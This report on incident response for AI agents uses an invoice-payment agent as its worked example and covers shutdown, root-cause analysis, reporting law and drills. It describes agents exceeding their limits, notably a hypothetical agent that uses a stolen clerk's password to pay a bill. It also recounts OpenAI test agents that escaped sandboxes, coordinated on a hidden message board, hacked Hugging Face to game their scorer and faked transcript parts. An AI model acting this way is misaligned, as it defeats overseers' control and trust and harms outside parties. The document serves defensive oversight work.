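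Planted cases can help show whether errors come from the clerk or the working conditions. If nearly every clerk misses the same case, the cause is probably the screen or the schedule. If one clerk keeps missing cases that the others catch, that clerk may need training or different work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews, so the company should agree with staff beforehand on how it will use them.

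The clerk also needs to be able to reject an action without a supervisor's signature. If rejecting requires a signature and approving takes one click, the clerk will approve more than they should, especially on the last day of the month. If the department can't spare 20 hours for 200 reviews, it should limit what the agent may do so that fewer actions need approval.

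## What should happen when an agent exceeds its authority?

Some bad requests will get past the clerk, and an agent can also break a limit without asking anyone. The October *Key Practices* from NIST, NSA and CISA is the most detailed official guide to what should happen next. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, says the guide is voluntary and mainly concerns training and evaluation, especially of unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. NSA (2026) has since urged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

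The guide has ten practices in five stages. A finance department could apply them on a much smaller scale:

| Stage | Practice | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Narrow tools, a daily payment total, and a stop switch that also reaches sub-agents |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Named people on call, severity levels, drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | An alert if the agent uses a login that isn't its own |
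| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Make a forbidden test call and check that the alert arrives |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Copy the logs, the agent's memory and its open tasks |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down | Stop all three agents and hold unsent payments |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the incident with a dummy payment tool |
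| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Call the supplier and the bank |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Check whether any law requires a report |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Warn other users of the same product |

The practices are only seven weeks old, so nobody knows yet how well they work.

### Control incidents and near-misses

A control incident requires a significant, uninstructed action that compromises the operator's oversight or limits, including implicit limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

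If the agent obeys a fraudster's hidden instruction to pay $900, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the payment as an instructed action. It is therefore a security incident, but not primarily a control incident.

Suppose the agent has a $4,000 bill that it is not allowed to pay. It finds a clerk's password in an old email, logs in as the clerk and pays the bill. This is probably a control incident, because nobody suggested it and the agent bypassed both the limit and the person who should have decided. If the agent had used the password only to read an order it could already see, the action might not be significant enough to count as one. If the password had expired and the login had failed, "near-miss" would be a fair label, since only luck would have prevented the payment.

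If text in an invoice led the agent to exceed its authority, the department should restrict what invoice text can influence. If the agent looked for a way around its limit, the department has to find out why, and whether it would do the same with other limits. Staff usually can't tell which of these happened when they first see a strange payment, so they should contain the agent in the same way for both and classify the incident later.

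NSA's announcement describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". That would include actions caused by the hidden instruction. A company counting its incidents should use the definition in the *Key Practices*, or it will count attacks and unprompted overreach together.

### Stopping the invoice agent

NIST, NSA and CISA call for mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. For the agent with the clerk's password, a sensible order would be:

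1. Block new actions. The enforcement point denies every call that changes something. This takes about a second and destroys no evidence.
2. Suspend the agent and its sub-agents. Staff should pause them rather than delete them, because deleting a running agent can erase its working files.
3. Revoke credentials. This includes the agent's tokens, everything it granted to sub-agents and, in this case, the clerk's password.
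4. Save the state and the logs. Staff copy the agent's instructions, memory, recent inputs and unfinished tasks to storage that it can't reach.
5. Reverse what they can. They withdraw unsent payments, ask the bank to recall sent ones and restore changed supplier records. People should do this work, since nobody yet knows what is wrong with the agent.
6. Check before restarting. Someone confirms that the route the agent used is closed and that it left nothing behind.

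Stopping only the main agent would not be enough. A document reader is usually a separate process with its own token, perhaps on another machine. It keeps running until it finishes or something stops it, and puts its results in a queue. Many companies also use software that automatically restarts crashed programs, and it could restart the invoice agent a minute after an engineer stopped it. The agent would then work through the queue. Payments already in the 5 p.m. batch would go to the bank even if all three agents were off. Cascading revocation cancels the tokens, but staff also have to stop the processes, the queue and the batch.

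### When stopping does harm

Software can stop an agent much faster than a person can, but it will sometimes do so for no reason. If the invoice agent stops for a day, clerks need almost five hours to handle its payments, which costs about $240 at $50 an hour. With a daily limit of $20,000, a real incident could cost up to $20,000 a day. If *q* is the share of alarms that are real, an automatic stop is worth its cost when:

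q × 20,000 > 240

This gives a threshold of 1.2%, or about one real alarm in every 83. If a real incident typically cost $2,000, the threshold would rise to 12%. Either way, the invoice agent is a good candidate for automatic shutdown, because clerks can take over its work and suppliers can wait a day.

Other agents are harder to stop safely. If an agent orders medicines for a hospital, a day without orders could do more harm than one wrong order. An agent stopped while moving records between databases could leave half of them in each. Even the invoice agent will pay an invoice twice if it is stopped after the bank accepts the payment but before the agent marks the invoice as paid, because the invoice will still look unpaid when the agent restarts. The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference before sending it, so that the payment service rejects a repeat.

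Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, advises companies to draw up a decision tree for containment in advance, covering what they can isolate without breaking live services and the consequences of doing nothing. For the invoice agent, the mildest option is to block payments and let matching continue. The next is to let the agent finish the current payment and then stop, which is reasonable for a fault such as misread postcodes. If the agent is working around its limits, staff should stop it at once and repair any half-finished work afterwards, because a delay gives it more chances to do so.

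Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the *Key Practices* call for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That makes sense for restarting, but a company shouldn't have to reach an executive at 3 a.m. before stopping an agent. The person on call should be able to stop it alone, and someone more senior should have to approve the restart.

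### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. They worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and one another, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

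Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and had started looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for other agents on a server meant only to supply software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, hoping to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents realised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the others.

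OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. It shows how many chances the company had to intervene:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training; some reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this around May 26 |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights on the software server | Responders followed up an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
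| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7–8 | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | Had resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
| July 19–21 | | Detected suspicious activity, linked it to Hugging Face, informed the company, began containment and disclosed the incident publicly |

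Under the October definition, the June events were a control incident. OpenAI's responders had correctly traced the alert to the test, but containment of the break-in did not begin until July 20, more than three weeks later. By then, Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not end the attack either. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity on July 12 to many agents reaching the end of their runs, and to the attack yielding little that helped them fool the scorer.

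OpenAI took several of the right steps on July 5. It took the server offline, saved the evidence and revoked the credentials. The response failed when the tests restarted. OpenAI had blocked the routes the agents had used, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how much the message board mattered. The tests resumed two days later, and within another day the agents had found a new way to communicate.

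Restarting with fresh agents is unsafe until staff have cleaned the environment, because earlier agents may leave behind material that new ones can use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another model found material from earlier agents that it could use to create a new administrator credential. The investigators also describe "trip-wires" that agents set up to send information to the message board after the agents had stopped running.

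Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safety guardrails blocked much of the work. Its team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A company that plans to use a model for incident response should test it on realistic attack data beforehand.

The evidence about what the agents did is strong, since the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning. The evidence about OpenAI's response is weaker. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The account of missed alerts therefore comes from OpenAI alone, although it reflects poorly on the company. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but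 the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US air crash investigators get.

Afterwards, OpenAI announced a plan covering security and containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It includes tighter network controls for research, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a centralised response process. OpenAI also says that its product guardrails would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If that is true, the company had weaker monitoring for agents whose safeguards it had deliberately removed than for agents that still had them.

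Johnson reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also said over the summer that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. The *Key Practices* followed in October, and some of their advice closely fits the OpenAI case, such as restricting agents to intended communication channels and using infrastructure only once. They also warn against relying solely on other AI systems to restrain agents. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories quickly tightened containment after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind. The missed alerts only partly support this, because in June the monitoring tool worked but people misjudged what it had found.

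### Finding the root cause

A root-cause analysis asks why an incident happened, and keeps asking until it reaches something that someone can change. "The agent used a clerk's password" describes the event but doesn't explain it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes are not sufficient for understanding agents. They propose looking for three kinds of factor:

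| Factor | What it covers | In the password case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model, its training, its instructions and its tools | The payment service accepts a clerk's login from the agent's machine |
| Context | What the agent encountered | An overdue bill, and a password in an old email |
| Cognition | How the agent understood the task and chose its actions | It put "clear all overdue invoices today" ahead of its payment limit |

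Investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The documentation might show that an engineer added the sentence about overdue invoices the week before, which no activity log would reveal.

The third factor is the hardest to establish, because the agent's stated reasons may be incomplete. Replaying the incident can help. Suppose the engineer restores the saved state, connects a dummy payment tool and runs the agent 20 times. The agent uses the password in six runs. The engineer then deletes the sentence about overdue invoices and runs the agent 20 more times, and it never uses the password. If the true rate were still 30%, the chance of 20 clean runs would be less than 0.1% (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008), so the sentence almost certainly contributed. But 20 clean runs are compatible with a remaining rate of up to about 15%, by the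 rule of three, so deleting the sentence isn't enough. The payment service should also reject a clerk's login from the agent's machine.

A fault tree helps to find such fixes by working back from the harm to the conditions that produced it. The $4,000 payment needed a password within reach, an agent that used it and a payment service that accepted it. Removing any one of these would have prevented the payment. The payment service's acceptance is the best place to start because it doesn't depend on the model's behavior. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes work by Mylius that uses language models to suggest possible causes for a fault tree from incident reports. The paper also considers incident analysis in AI safety to be at an early stage and warns that collecting reports doesn't reduce risk by itself.

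The first explanation of an incident may be wrong, as the Hugging Face case shows. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's initial account as agents breaking in to steal the test's solutions. The later investigation found that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Hiding the solutions better would have done little to address that motive, while removing the impossible tasks might have done more. However, the investigators inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, and agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. This is another reason to keep records outside the agents' reach.

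METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training and deployment produced the agents' motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do or review this work. A finance department can't study how a provider trained its model, but it can keep its own logs and tool records and ask for a contract that requires the vendor to preserve evidence and answer an investigator's questions. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend that developers and deployers retain specified information and make it available on request.

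### Reporting duties

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others. Incident reporting, the focus of most of the law, is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets set criteria.

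Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates, counted from when it learns of the incident, are:

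| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The provider must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the analysis of causes. This rule fits the advice to suspend an agent rather than delete it. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

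In practice, the reporting duty in Article 73 begins in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and the Digital Omnibus does not appear to move that date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postpones both the rules that define those systems and the logging duties.

Even for a high-risk system, a $4,000 payment to a genuine supplier would hardly be a serious incident. Article 73 also depends on harm, while the US definition depends on how the agent behaved. An agent that escapes its sandbox and damages nothing has caused a control incident but probably not a serious incident under EU law. If a fraudster's hidden instruction leads a high-risk system to injure someone, that is a serious incident under EU law but probably not a control incident.

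In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 will require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media reported in *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) that CISA expected to finish the necessary rule by September. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10. CISA has meanwhile added detail about attack techniques to its incident reports.

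Even if these laws don't apply, the company may have to notify someone. Data protection law can apply if suppliers' personal details leak, and contracts with banks, insurers and customers often set their own deadlines for notification. The incident plan should list these duties and the person responsible for each, so that staff don't have to look them up during an incident.

When a company has bought its agent, it can be unclear who is responsible. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists how to divide duties among developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST also plans to update its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents.

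### Do the US practices neglect victims?

In a December 3 opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the *Key Practices* for leaving the victims of such incidents dangerously exposed. However, practice 8 covers coordinating with affected parties, and practice 10 covers informing the public. Another recommendation is that organisations set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, which would have given Hugging Face somewhere to send its evidence.

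The criticism is stronger on the question of who holds the power. The practices are for the organisation that runs the agent, and because they are voluntary, a victim can't insist on them. A victim can't activate the agent's stop switch or read its logs, and may not know whose agent it is dealing with. Hugging Face spent several days responding to an intrusion before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source. Even a well-intentioned operator will not coordinate with anyone if it never detects what its agent did.

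If the finance department's agent changes a supplier's bank details without permission, the department should tell the supplier the same day which record changed, which payments went to the wrong account and whom to call. It should also put a phone number that a person answers on its payment notices. Both measures cost little, and the phone number is useful because a supplier may notice a missing payment before any monitor does.

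### Drills and severity levels

NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to set severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, but list severity scoring among the areas for future work, so there is no official scale to copy. The company could begin with three levels:

| Level | Test | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The limit held | Login with an expired password fails | Keep the agent supervised and investigate within a week |
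| 2 | The agent broke a limit, and the company can repair the effects | $4,000 goes early to a genuine supplier | Stop the agent; the finance manager approves any restart |
| 3 | Outsiders suffer harm, or nobody can undo the effects | Payments go to a fraudster's account | Stop all three agents, inform the supplier and the bank; an executive approves any restart |

The levels measure consequences, so staff can assign one before they know whether the agent acted on an attacker's instructions. A level 1 event still deserves attention because the same attempt with a working password would have been level 2, and the agent may be just as persistent next time.

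Most available drills are discussions. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* consisted of two exercises in which participants talked through an AI security incident. The second tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. These exercises can reveal that two managers each expect the other to call the bank, but they can't show whether the stop switch works.

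The department therefore also needs a technical drill. On a quiet Saturday, an engineer could connect the dummy payment tool, start the invoice agent with several sub-agents, and ask whoever is on call to stop everything. The engineer would then record when the last action happened and what was still running. The timing matters because an agent stuck in a loop that pays $900 every 20 seconds would use up its $20,000 daily limit in less than eight minutes, so a stop that takes ten minutes would save nothing that day.
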